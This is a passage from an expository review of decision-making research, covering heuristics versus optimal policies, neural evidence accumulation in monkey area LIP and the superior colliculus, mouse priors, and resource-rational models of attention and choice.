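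The researchers then removed the deadlines for ten more sessions. The optimal policy was again to look longer, and three people slowed down, but their bounds did not quite return to the original height. They may still have believed that looking longer was risky, or expected the conditions to change again. The incomplete return also counts against the simplest rule of thumb, which is to hurry for a few trials after each cancellation. Under that rule alone, their bounds should have returned fully to the original height once the cancellations stopped.

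### When a shortcut stops paying

Yeon and Rahnev (2020) briefly showed people an array of circles in four colours and asked which colour was most common, offering either all four colours or two of them as answers. People's choices suggested that they remembered only the colour that had seemed most common, and guessed when it was not among the answers. An ideal observer would keep track of the evidence for all four colours.

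But the most common colour was always one of the answers, so remembering a single colour usually worked. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) made this shortcut less and less useful over three experiments with 30 people each. They added trials that left out the most common colour, and changed how many of the 49 circles had each colour. In the third experiment, half of all trials offered only the two rarest colours.

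The table shows how well three models fitted the choices, measured by average AIC relative to the best model, so zero marks the best fit. The first two rows are for the version of the task closest to the original, which the third experiment left out.

| Experiment | Circles of each colour | Remembers one colour | Remembers two | Remembers all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 11, 11, 11 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
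| 2 | 20, 17, 9, 3 | 8.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 23, 19, 6, 1 | 72.8 | 27.6 | 0 |

In the third experiment, people used information about more than two colours. A researcher who had seen only the original task might have mistaken a shortcut for a limit on what people can represent.

It is less certain that people changed strategy as the shortcut lost its value. Each experiment had different participants, and the researchers chose the colours in the later experiments partly to make the models' predictions differ more. The first experiment could hardly distinguish the models, so its participants may also have kept track of all four colours.

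The second experiment compared the same people on two versions of the task. The harder version included trials without the most common colour. For people who started with it, a model in which people remember all four colours fitted those trials almost as well as one in which they remember two. For people who started with the easier version and then moved to the harder one, the two-colour model fitted much better, by 18 points. They seem to have kept a strategy that had worked well enough before, instead of adopting the best one for the new trials.

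### Learning from rewards alone

When behaviour does follow a change in the task, a simple learning rule may be responsible. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025), four rats were trained to classify sounds as low or high. Every ten sessions or so, the experimenters changed how often each sound occurred or how often a correct response earned a reward. The rats' cutoff between "low" and "high" generally moved towards the new optimum, and they collected about 97% of the rewards available to an animal with their hearing.

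These near-optimal cutoffs took time to develop. A condition typically lasted about 5,000 trials, and the rats were further from the optimum in the first three sessions than in the last three. The rule that described their behaviour best works roughly as follows. After each reward, the cutoff moves back slightly towards its neutral position and then takes a small step that makes the rewarded response more likely. Unrewarded trials change nothing. In its simplest form, with a step of size δ and a factor γ just below one for the move back, the cutoff settles where

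cutoff = δ/(1 − γ) × (share of rewards from "low" − share from "high").

For example, if δ is 0.04, γ is 0.99 and 60% of rewards come from answering "low", the cutoff settles 0.8 standard deviations from neutral, in the direction that makes "low" more common. If rewards for both answers become half as frequent, each answer's share of the rewards stays the same, so the cutoff does too. The optimal cutoff also stays the same, and the rats' cutoffs were about the same in rich and lean conditions.

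This rule needs no prior, likelihood or calculation of expected payoff. The animals may still have represented some uncertainty, because the best-fitting version takes larger steps after rewards for sounds that are hard to classify. The same version best fitted the choices of four pigeons that classified shades of grey.

Similar learning might account for changes in bounds. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* (Hsiao and Lo, 2013) simulated a brain circuit whose connections change under the influence of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Hsiao and Lo chose settings that maximised reward rate in one condition, and the circuit also made optimal decisions in others with the same settings.

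A rule of thumb could produce much of what people did in the pigeon task too. Suppose a person waits for the pigeon to go slightly further after a heavily penalised error, and slightly less far after a run of slow, correct answers. Their bound will rise when the penalty for errors increases, and in a hard block, where errors are more frequent. It will be the same for easy and hard trials that are mixed unpredictably, because the person adjusts it only between trials. The adjustments would have to be small or come early in a block, since bounds varied little from trial to trial. To explain the changes within trials, the rule would also need an addition, such as separate bounds before and after the timer runs out.

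A partial adjustment in the right direction rules out a completely fixed habit and shows that behaviour depends on the payoffs or the evidence. That dependence may be explanatory whatever process produces it. But partial adjustment is weak evidence that people represent the quantities in the optimal policy. People may adjust too little because they have a mistaken prior, have not finished learning, or follow a rule that only roughly tracks the optimum.

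Researchers can separate these possibilities with tasks in which a likely rule and the optimal policy would produce opposite changes in behaviour. The laboratory that tested the rats had done this in an earlier experiment, and the animals' cutoffs were negatively correlated with the optimal ones. Researchers can also announce a new payoff, withhold feedback, and look at the first few decisions. Someone who can work out the new policy should change at once, but someone who learns only from rewards should not change yet, because they have received no feedback. The pigeon task suits this test because it yields a bound on every trial.

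## Looking for the policy in the brain

A simple learning rule can adjust behaviour much as an optimal policy would, so neuroscientists have looked in the brain for the quantities the policy uses, such as the accumulated evidence, the bound and the prior.

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that such a quantity is part of the mechanism. First, some neural activity should track the quantity from moment to moment. Second, it should do so in ways that rival models do not predict, because many signals rise before a decision for other reasons, such as preparing a movement. Third, disturbing the activity should change decisions as the model predicts. Researchers have come closest to finding all three in monkeys that do the dot task and answer by moving their eyes.

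### Adding up evidence in area LIP

Most of this work concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct attention and eye movements. Many LIP neurons fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. If one of the two answer targets is there, the neuron's firing rises while the evidence favours that target and falls while it favours the other. These changes begin about 200 milliseconds after the dots start to move and are steeper when the motion is stronger. Just before the monkey looks at the target, firing reaches about the same level whether the decision was easy or hard. A running total that stops at a bound would behave this way.

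But these ramps are averages over many trials. If firing jumped at a different moment on each trial, the average would still be a smooth ramp. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the problem to working out how a flock turns by watching one bird at a time. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys, which gave them a usable signal for each trial.

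In a diffusion process without bounds, the variance of the total grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between the totals at two moments is

correlation = √(earlier time / later time).

The totals after 100 and 200 milliseconds of accumulation should therefore have a correlation of 0.71, and those after 100 and 300 milliseconds a correlation of 0.58. If each trial were a smooth ramp with its own slope, every correlation would be 1. After the researchers allowed for smoothing and recording noise, the signals followed the diffusion pattern closely. This match is weaker evidence against sudden jumps than against ramps, because if 10% of trials had jumped by the earlier moment and 20% by the later one, the correlation would be 0.67, which is hard to distinguish from 0.71. But the single-trial traces meandered and gradually spread apart, which looks more like diffusion.

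Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was also more likely to choose the corresponding target, and chose it sooner, when the signal was higher. This relationship strengthened as the trial went on. Once the researchers took account of the signal at 550 milliseconds, its earlier values were much less useful for predicting behaviour. An accumulator should have this property, because the later total already contains the earlier one. A few other LIP neurons responded to the direction in which the dots moved. Their activity was only weakly linked to the choice, and the link did not strengthen during the trial, as expected if they carry the momentary evidence rather than its total.

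### What changes when monkeys hurry

In the drift-diffusion model, a decider who puts speed ahead of accuracy has a lower bound. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, tested in two monkeys whether LIP neurons likewise reach a lower firing level when the animal commits to an answer. In the "speed" regime, a correct answer earned a drink immediately. In the "accuracy" regime, the drink came no sooner than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots began to move, so answering very quickly did not bring it sooner. Each regime lasted for many daily sessions. The monkeys took about 160 to 175 milliseconds longer to answer in the accuracy regime and made fewer errors.

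A diffusion model with fixed bounds explained the change by a 43% shorter distance from the starting point to the bound in the speed regime. Yet the firing level just before the eye movement was about the same in both regimes. Under speed pressure, firing was instead higher early in the decision and then rose faster, whichever way the dots moved.

To isolate this extra activity, the researchers averaged the firing over all motion strengths and both directions, so that evidence for and against the target cancelled out. The remainder is an urgency signal, which pushes neurons towards the commitment level regardless of the evidence. It grew during the trial in both regimes and was higher in the speed regime. This difference was present before the dots started moving in one monkey and appeared 100 milliseconds after they started in the other.

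A higher starting firing rate and an urgency signal both amount to a lower bound, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a monkey commits to a target when the neurons for that target reach 60 spikes per second. If they start at 30 and there is no urgency, the evidence has to add another 30. If they start at 36 and urgency has added 6 by half a second into the trial, the evidence has to add only 18. Adding the same amount to the neurons for both targets affects choices and response times exactly as lowering both bounds would.

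As a harder test, Hanks and colleagues used the measured urgency signals to set the difference in the bound between the two regimes. They fitted only three parameters to the behaviour, each with the same value in both regimes. The model accounted for 99% of the variation in one monkey's accuracy and response times and 97% in the other's. The growth of the signal over time contributed most to the fit. Leaving it out worsened the BIC by 593 points for one monkey and 170 for the other, while leaving out the difference in starting level worsened it by only 53 and 4. A weakness is that the researchers recorded different neurons in the two regimes, 35 in each, so they had to scale each neuron's firing by its response in a simpler task before comparing the regimes.

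The urgency signal also bears on the dispute about fixed and falling bounds. When difficulty varies, slow answers tend to be less accurate. A falling bound explains this, but so does a fixed bound if the quality of the evidence also varies randomly between trials with the same motion. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, point out that this variation must have a source. The obvious candidates are neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which respond to the direction of motion, but their random fluctuations typically last less than a tenth of a second, too short to favour one direction for a whole trial. The variation could still arise in how later stages weigh MT's signals. O'Connell and colleagues also describe urgency in electrical recordings of people preparing to respond, so it is not limited to monkeys.

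These results don't show that the monkeys had worked out the best bound. Hanks and colleagues did not calculate the optimal policy for either regime, and the monkeys were slow to change. After the researchers removed the delay before the reward, both monkeys kept answering slowly for days. One sped up over 15 sessions once errors no longer led to a time-out. The other sped up only after the researchers also made the dots disappear after 600 milliseconds on half of the trials. The urgency signal seems to implement a stopping rule that the monkeys had learned gradually.

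### Silencing LIP

If LIP adds up the evidence, silencing it should disrupt decisions. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, first confirmed that LIP neurons in their two monkeys showed the usual ramping activity. They then measured how well a single neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the display was the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIP neurons averaged 0.70 and MT neurons 0.54.

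The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which could easily be chance, and did not shift the monkeys towards either answer. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because electrodes beside the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, and when the monkeys could look at either of two targets for a reward, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Since the monkeys could do without LIP, even though its activity best predicted their choice, LIP might merely reflect a decision made elsewhere.

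However, the experiment could not test the stopping rule, because the dots moved for about a second on every trial and the monkeys could answer only afterwards.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that other parts of the brain had taken over. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys, covering about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had silenced. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. The bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons stayed silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

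An average over a long session could miss an effect like this. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of recovery within and across their sessions and found none, but they had silenced a smaller region, and the remaining LIP neurons might have compensated almost at once. So a null result from silencing an area does not prove that the area normally plays no part.

Even so, the result gives only limited support to the idea that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing it shifted the monkeys' preference but did not consistently make them worse at telling the stimuli apart. A shift makes sense if each side of LIP holds one of two competing totals, since the intact side still has evidence about both answers. It also makes sense if LIP directs attention or eye movements to one side of space.

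### What ends a decision

The evidence from disturbing the brain is better for the stopping rule. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded simultaneously from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from LIP and helps trigger eye movements, in monkeys that could answer whenever they liked. Averaged over trials, activity in the two areas looked similar, as earlier studies had found. On single trials, LIP activity drifted and wandered, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts, the largest of which began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. They suggested that the colliculus detects when LIP activity has gone far enough and ends the decision.

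To test this, they silenced a small part of the colliculus on one side. The diffusion model predicts that if this raises the bound for one answer, the monkey will choose that answer less often, take longer when it does choose it, and become more sensitive to the motion, because it now needs more evidence to decide. All three changes occurred. The gain in sensitivity is particularly informative because damage to a decision process would normally make performance worse. In the fitted model, the bound for the affected answer rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after an injection of salt water.

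Slower eye movements could not explain the result. Answers to the affected side took 0.18 seconds longer on average, but simple instructed eye movements took only 0.05 seconds longer. LIP activity also kept building and was about 28% higher than usual by the time the monkey answered. This would be expected if the signal to stop were harder to trigger, so that evidence kept accumulating.

The threshold in the brain still differs slightly from the one in the model. A high firing rate in LIP predicted the end of a decision less well than a high rate combined with a sudden further increase. On about 10% of trials, the colliculus produced bursts that did not end the decision. Another group had silenced the colliculus and found a bias but no other signs of a raised bound. Stine and colleagues suggest that those monkeys may not have been using a threshold to decide. They also doubt that the colliculus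 ends every kind of decision, since answers given by hand probably depend on other circuits.

### One total, two groups of neurons

In the standard task, an eye movement shows both what the monkey decided and when. Steinemann and colleagues found that the two were also hard to separate in LIP activity. A pattern of activity they chose because it signalled an imminent answer predicted which answer the monkey would give almost as well as a pattern chosen to predict the answer.

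In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated a monkey's report that it had seen enough from its report of the dots' direction. When the monkey had seen enough, it looked at a neutral blue target, and the dots vanished. It then followed a moving point back to the centre of the screen before looking at one of two red targets to report the direction.

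The monkeys could have used a timer to decide when to stop and used the evidence only to choose an answer. To test this, So and colleagues compared three models. In the first, a single running total of the evidence determined both when the monkey stopped and what it answered. In the second, the monkey stopped at a time unrelated to the evidence. In the third, a separate process determined when the monkey stopped, and it responded to the strength of the motion but not its direction. The first model explained the behaviour of both monkeys best.

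In LIP, though, the two reports involved different activity. Across 3,566 neurons, the pattern that predicted when the monkey would stop was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted its answer. Of the neurons that contributed to either pattern, only 14% contributed to both in one monkey and 27% in the other, roughly what chance would produce. But random fluctuations in the "what" activity predicted later fluctuations in the "when" activity, so the two patterns were linked.

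As the diffusion model predicts, stopping depends on the evidence for the eventual answer. But the model's single total does not correspond to a fixed group of neurons, because the neurons involved depend on how the animal has to respond. The order of the fluctuations also does not prove that one group drives the other, since a third area could influence both with different delays. Michael Shadlen is an author of every LIP study described here except Katz and colleagues', so similar results from other laboratories would strengthen the case considerably.

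### How neurons could represent uncertainty

Bayesian models also require the brain to keep track of how reliable its evidence is. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed one way it could do this, the probabilistic population code. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains the central idea, that the variability of neurons is part of how the brain encodes probabilities and not just a nuisance.

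A small example shows how this can work. Suppose one group of neurons fires 6 spikes on average when the dots go left and 3 when they go right, and a second group does the opposite. If the counts vary randomly around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, then

log odds of "left" = (spikes from first group − spikes from second group) × ln 2.

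A difference of two spikes means the odds of "left" are four to one. If similar neurons responding to an independent source of evidence, such as another sense, differ by three spikes, the odds from that source are eight to one. Adding the spikes gives a difference of five and odds of 32 to one, which is 4 × 8, as Bayes's rule requires.

If a dimmer display halves all the average counts, the formula stays the same. The typical difference falls from 3 spikes to 1.5, so the formula yields lower confidence. A brain with this code could give each source its proper weight just by adding up spikes. It could add in a prior the same way.

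Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020), in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*, tested whether animals use information of this kind. Monkeys saw a striped pattern and reported which of two categories it belonged to. The categories had the same average orientation, but one varied much more widely around it, so the best answer depended on the observer's uncertainty. Suppose the categories have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees, and a pattern appears tilted 10 degrees from the average. If the observer's error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the pattern probably comes from the wide category. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the narrow category is more likely, because the error could easily account for the extra tilt.

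The researchers used the activity of neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex to estimate a likelihood for every possible orientation on each trial. A model that used the whole likelihood, including its width, predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that used only the best single estimate. The advantage remained after they controlled for the orientation the monkey had actually seen. This suggests that random fluctuations in the visual cortex changed how uncertain the monkey was, and that the monkey took this uncertainty into account.

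Testing for such fluctuations matters because uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs, as Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*. A neuron that simply fired more for faint patterns would correlate with uncertainty even if the rest of the brain never used its firing as a signal of uncertainty. Walker and colleagues distinguish studies that start from a theory of how neurons encode the stimulus from those that look for any activity related to uncertainty. The first kind can reveal more about how a belief is built, but its conclusions depend on the theory.

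Other theories remain possible. In *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) propose that activity at each moment is a sample from the posterior, so greater uncertainty makes responses more variable. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) propose that the brain reads uncertainty from differences between neurons in how strongly they amplify their input. They found that this variability changed with uncertainty in two visual areas of monkeys.

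Data may not be able to distinguish sampling from a probabilistic population code. Shivkumar and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, proved that under a simple model of images, neurons that produce samples also form a probabilistic population code for a quantity such as orientation. Walker, Cotton and colleagues' result is good evidence that visual cortex carries usable information about uncertainty, but it doesn't show which code the cortex uses. They also relied on natural fluctuations in neural activity instead of altering it, so something else could have affected both the neurons and the choices.

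The optimal policy requires a measure of confidence in the dot task too, and confidence should be lower for late answers. The average firing of LIP neurons at commitment is about the same for early and late answers, so it cannot provide this measure. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* reanalyses LIP recordings from the dot task and finds information about confidence in the pattern of activity across the population.

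### The mouse's prior

The most extensive search for a prior comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups that train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. For blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appears on one side 80% of the time, then the favoured side switches without warning. On some trials the pattern has zero contrast, so it is invisible and the mouse can rely only on what it has learned about the block.

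Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed data from 139 mice. The mice were right on 58.7% of the invisible trials. The researchers compared this with an observer who calculates the Bayes-optimal prior from all previous patterns and chooses each side with the probability given by that prior. This observer would be right 61.1% of the time.

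The benchmark has an optimal belief but not an optimal policy. Someone who is 80% sure of "right" and answers "right" on 80% of trials will be correct 68% of the time, whereas always answering "right" would give 80%. The mice were therefore close to an observer that falls short of the best possible accuracy. They also took about twice as long as the benchmark to recover after a switch.

To find out where the brain holds the prior, the researchers tried to predict its Bayes-optimal value from neural activity recorded before each pattern appeared. Both the prior and the recordings drift slowly, so they can seem related by accident. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial sequences of patterns for each session and checked whether the activity predicted the real prior better than priors computed from the artificial sequences. It did in 73 of 242 brain regions (about 30%), ranging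 from early visual areas to regions that control movement. When a mouse's neural activity indicated a stronger expectation of "right", the mouse was more likely to answer "right" on invisible trials.

Mice might also have leaned towards the side they expected, in which case the neural activity could have reflected posture. Video of the animals' bodies predicted the prior in 38% of the sessions the researchers could check, but neural activity still predicted the part of the prior that the video could not.

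The choices of most mice fitted better with a running average of their own recent choices than with the Bayes-optimal prior, which complicates what otherwise looks like good evidence for a Bayesian brain. In this average, each choice counts a little over four-fifths as much as the one after it. A mouse can follow this rule without knowing how long blocks last or how strongly they favour one side. In simulations, using it instead of the optimal prior reduced performance by only 1.9%, because a mouse that usually answers correctly will mostly have chosen the favoured side.

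The two accounts differ most clearly after mistakes. Suppose the pattern was on the right and the mouse answered "left". The mouse could work out from the missing reward that the pattern was on the right, so the Bayes-optimal prior would shift right, whereas a running average of choices would shift left. Mice that use the running average should therefore do worse on an invisible trial after an error than after a correct answer, and they did. The researchers also simulated answers using the prior they had decoded from neural activity, and these too were worse after errors. The last five or six choices all affected the neural signal, so it was not just a trace of the latest movement.

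Neural activity also predicted the running average better than it predicted the Bayes-optimal prior. But the researchers could not tell which individual regions held the running average, because their statistical check requires artificial sessions, and they could not create artificial choices without an exact model of how the mice behave.

How widely the brain represents the prior may depend partly on the task. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) had mice classify tones while the reward for each answer changed between blocks. They recorded the expectation in the medial prefrontal cortex, but the auditory cortex represented the tones regardless of it. Expecting a side to be correct and getting a larger reward for choosing it can have the same effect on choices, and the two experiments may have differed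 in which of these they involved.

Findling and colleagues note that the log odds of the prior could be read from neural activity by simple addition, as a probabilistic population code requires. This is only weak evidence for that code, because a belief about just two possibilities is simple enough to fit many codes. The mice may well combine their prior with what they see in a roughly Bayesian way, since their preference for the favoured side was strongest when the pattern was invisible and nearly disappeared when it was clear. But the prior itself comes from a heuristic.

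### The missing quantities

Neural evidence is strongest for the parts of the policy that the drift-diffusion model already contains. On single trials, LIP activity resembles a running total of the evidence, although other areas can take over its role. Disturbing the colliculus changes decisions much as raising a bound would. Neural recordings of urgency have successfully predicted behaviour, but these experiments did not alter the urgency signal. Nor did anyone disturb the neural signals for the mouse's prior or for uncertainty in the visual cortex.

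None of the recordings shows that the brain represents the quantities that set the optimal bound in Bellman's equation: the reward rate, the cost of time and the expected value of waiting for more evidence. A monkey could stop at nearly the right moment without representing any of them if months of trial and error had shaped its urgency signal. Researchers could test this by changing the wait between trials, signalling the change with a cue the monkey already understands, and recording whether urgency changes by the amount calculated from the equation before the monkey can learn from new rewards.

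## Adding limits on memory, time and computation

The optimal policies so far assume that thinking takes no time or effort. In the dot task, looking uses up time that could earn rewards elsewhere, but updating a belief or working out the best bound does not. People forget things and can attend to only a little at once. Anderson's procedure allowed for such limits but asked researchers to assume as few as possible. Other researchers have since made the limits central. They specify which operations a mind can perform and how much time, memory or computation each one requires, and then derive the best way to use them. Such an optimum is a proposal about how people decide as well as about what they do.

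Herbert Simon suggested something similar in 1955, when he wrote that "what we call 'the environment' may lie, in part, within the skin". A person with a poor memory faces a different problem from a person with a good one, so the best solution may differ too.

### The best program a machine can run

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, made this idea precise using bounded optimality, a concept from artificial intelligence. They describe a person as a machine that can make certain observations, take certain actions and run certain programs. Each program produces a policy, which determines what the person does after any sequence of observations. A machine without limits could carry out any computable policy, but a limited machine can carry out only some of them, and the best policy overall may not be among them.

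The researcher therefore looks for the best program instead of the best policy:

best program = the program P, among those the machine can run, with the highest E_E[E_h[U(h)]].

Here h is a history, the sequence of observations and actions produced when the program runs in an environment E, and U(h) measures how good that history is. The inner average is over the histories that could occur in one environment, and the outer average is over the environments to which the person has adapted.

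To use the method, a researcher defines the machine, the environment and the utility, finds the best program, simulates it to obtain predictions, and compares these with what people do. The researcher chooses the program by its utility alone, even if another would fit the behavioural data better.

Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) applied this approach to a task in which people name the pitch of a tone and, at almost the same time, press a key in response to a visual pattern. People respond more slowly to the second stimulus when the two come close together. Many psychologists take this as evidence of a bottleneck, a limit that lets the mind select only one response at a time. Others think the mind can select both at once, and that people delay the second response because of what the task rewards.

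People earned more for responding quickly but lost points if they pressed the key before speaking. Response times vary from trial to trial, so aiming for a very short gap between the responses often leads to the wrong order, but aiming for a long one slows people down. Howes and colleagues modelled two machines, one with a bottleneck and one without, and found the program that earned the most points on each.

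The machines with and without a bottleneck both slowed down on the second response, so the slowing alone is not evidence of a bottleneck. The optimal programs accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in the timing of the second response across four experiments, and the machine with the bottleneck predicted response times more accurately. If the researchers had also fitted each machine's strategy to the data, they could have adjusted it to make up for a wrong assumption about the bottleneck.

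Lewis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people read a row of six four-letter strings and reported whether all of them were words. Three payment schemes weighted speed and accuracy differently. The machine's two adjustable settings were the certainty required about one string before looking at the next and the certainty required about the whole row before answering. Payment depended only on the final answer, but both the best program and people looked longer at each string when accuracy mattered more.

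The machine's limits included the time information takes to travel from the eye to the brain and the time needed to prepare and make an eye movement. When the researchers removed these delays and derived the best settings again, the predictions became worse, even though they chose the level of perceptual noise that best suited each version. This comparison provides much better evidence for the limits than a good fit alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such comparisons should generally be required, because if the optimum without a limit already matches behaviour, the behaviour is no evidence that the limit exists.

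*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends the same order of steps with a formal theory of learning from evidence. A researcher begins with the ideal optimum, uses departures from it to identify a limit such as a small memory, and then derives a new optimum that includes the limit.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to single decisions. The best procedure h, out of all those a brain can carry out, is the one with the highest

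expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources that h uses.

The cost is what those resources could have achieved elsewhere, because attention spent on one decision is not available for another.

The single-glimpse version of the dot task shows how this can favour a simple rule. The dots go right on 60% of trials, a glimpse is correct 75% of the time, a correct "left" earns one point, and an error loses one. Suppose a correct "right" earns two points. Reporting whatever the glimpse showed then earns an average of 0.95 points per trial, while always answering "right" earns 0.80. Attending to the dots is therefore worthwhile only if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 0.15 points per trial.

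If a correct "right" earns four points, always answering "right" earns 2.00 points and following the glimpse earns 1.85, so it is better to ignore the dots even if there is no penalty for looking. Applying Bayes's rule on every trial would never earn more than the better of these two simple rules, because it would always give the same answers as that rule. If there is a penalty for calculating, a person should use the better simple rule, provided that they know which one it is.

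Lieder and Griffiths set out five steps for a resource-rational analysis:

1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind could use, what they cost to run, and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in this class that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with behaviour.
5. Where they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

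The second and third steps make this a method for finding mechanisms. Anderson's procedure derived the best behaviour and left the algorithm open, whereas this one derives an algorithm. However, it can only find algorithms in the class the researcher proposed, so it will misdescribe a mind that works in some other way.

The best algorithm is often simple. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, the person can take it without looking at the other five. This is satisficing again. Economists have shown that a version of it is optimal for some problems in which information is costly.

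### Where to look before choosing

People who choose between snacks look back and forth between them before they decide. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, derived where they should look and for how long. In their model, a person learns only about the snack they are looking at, whereas in Tajima and colleagues' analysis of choosing a menu, evidence about both options arrived continuously. Evidence about the snack comes from memory and imagination, such as recalling how it tastes, and the model assumes that people think about whatever they look at.

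The state of the decision consists of an estimate of each snack's value, the precision of each estimate (one divided by its variance), and which snack the person looked at last. At each step, which represents a tenth of a second, the person can either take a noisy sample of one snack's value or stop and choose the snack with the highest estimate. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a sample changes the beliefs about that snack as follows:

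new precision = old precision + 1/σ²

new estimate = (old precision × old estimate + sample/σ²) / new precision.

Beliefs about the other snacks stay the same. Each sample carries a small penalty, and switching to another snack adds a further penalty. The aim is to maximise the value of the chosen snack minus all penalties.

Callaway and colleagues estimated the noise and costs from behaviour, in units of the standard deviation of the snacks' values. The noise was 2.6, so looking at one snack for a second reduces the uncertainty about its value from 1 to 0.64. The cost of that second is about 0.037, or a tenth of a point on the 21-point scale people used to rate the snacks. Switching to another snack adds the same cost as looking for another quarter of a second.

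The best policy compares each possible sample with stopping now:

value of a sample = expected improvement in the snack chosen − cost of this sample − expected cost of later samples.

The policy takes the sample with the highest value, or stops if none is above zero. A sample is useful only if it might change the choice, either because the best option turns out worse than it seemed or because another turns out better. Suppose that three snacks have estimated values of 5, 4 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the second snack is really worth more than 5 is 31%, but for the third it is only 2%, so the person should look at one of the two leading snacks. If the person has already studied the second snack so closely that its standard deviation is only 0.4, its chance falls to 0.6%, and the third becomes more worth looking at than the second. With only two snacks, new evidence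 about either one can reverse the choice, so which of them seems better shouldn't affect where the person looks.

Callaway and colleagues tested the policy on existing eye-tracking data from people who chose between two or three snacks. They fitted five parameters to half of the trials and tested the predictions on the other half. They used the same parameter values for two snacks as for three, so they could not explain differences between the two tasks by adjusting the parameters. They also allowed some randomness in where people look.

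Many of the predictions held. When choosing among three snacks, people were at first about as likely to look at the worst one as at any other, but they soon became less likely to look at it. This is what should happen if people learned a snack's value only by thinking about it. After looking at two of the three snacks, they were more likely to return to the first without looking at the third if they had rated the first highly. The first look lasted longer for better snacks when there were three to choose from, but not when there were two. Looks were longer overall with two snacks than with three. Looks also got longer during a trial until the last one, which the choice cut short.

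Other predictions failed. The model overestimated how often people choose between two snacks after looking at only one of them. With three snacks, it underestimated how long people spend on their first two looks and greatly overestimated the total time they take for difficult choices. It also predicted faster choices when all the snacks were good. Other experiments have found this effect, but these data showed no strong sign of it.

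An older finding is that people tend to choose the item they have looked at longer. In the model, this can happen because people initially expect the snacks to be worse than they are. The best-fitting prior mean was 58% of the snacks' true average rating. In the two-snack experiment, where the average rating was 3.5, the estimate for a typical snack would start at about 2, so looking at the snack would usually raise it. With three snacks, there is a second reason, which is that people both look at and choose the snacks that currently seem best. The model accurately predicted the preference for the last snack seen when there were three snacks, but predicted a much weaker preference than people showed when there were two.

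In *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021) independently derived a similar policy for choices between two options, where attention makes information more reliable. The policy also reproduced the link between looking and choosing. Because two groups reached similar conclusions with different methods, the match with human behaviour is less likely to depend on the details of one model.

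These results are good evidence that people direct their gaze partly by how valuable the options seem so far and how uncertain those estimates are. They are weaker evidence that people follow the optimal policy. The model's penalties for sampling and switching were estimated from the behaviour, which raises the problem of identifiability again, and Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a simpler rule in which people look more often at whatever seems better. The model also has no penalty for working out where to look next, which is the hardest part of the calculation, and Callaway and colleagues leave open how the brain does this.

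### Catching a ball

A simple rule can sometimes replace a hard calculation. According to the gaze heuristic, a fielder catches a high ball by fixing their eyes on it once it is high in the air and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. On this account, the fielder does this instead of estimating the ball's speed and direction, allowing for wind and spin, and working out where it will land.

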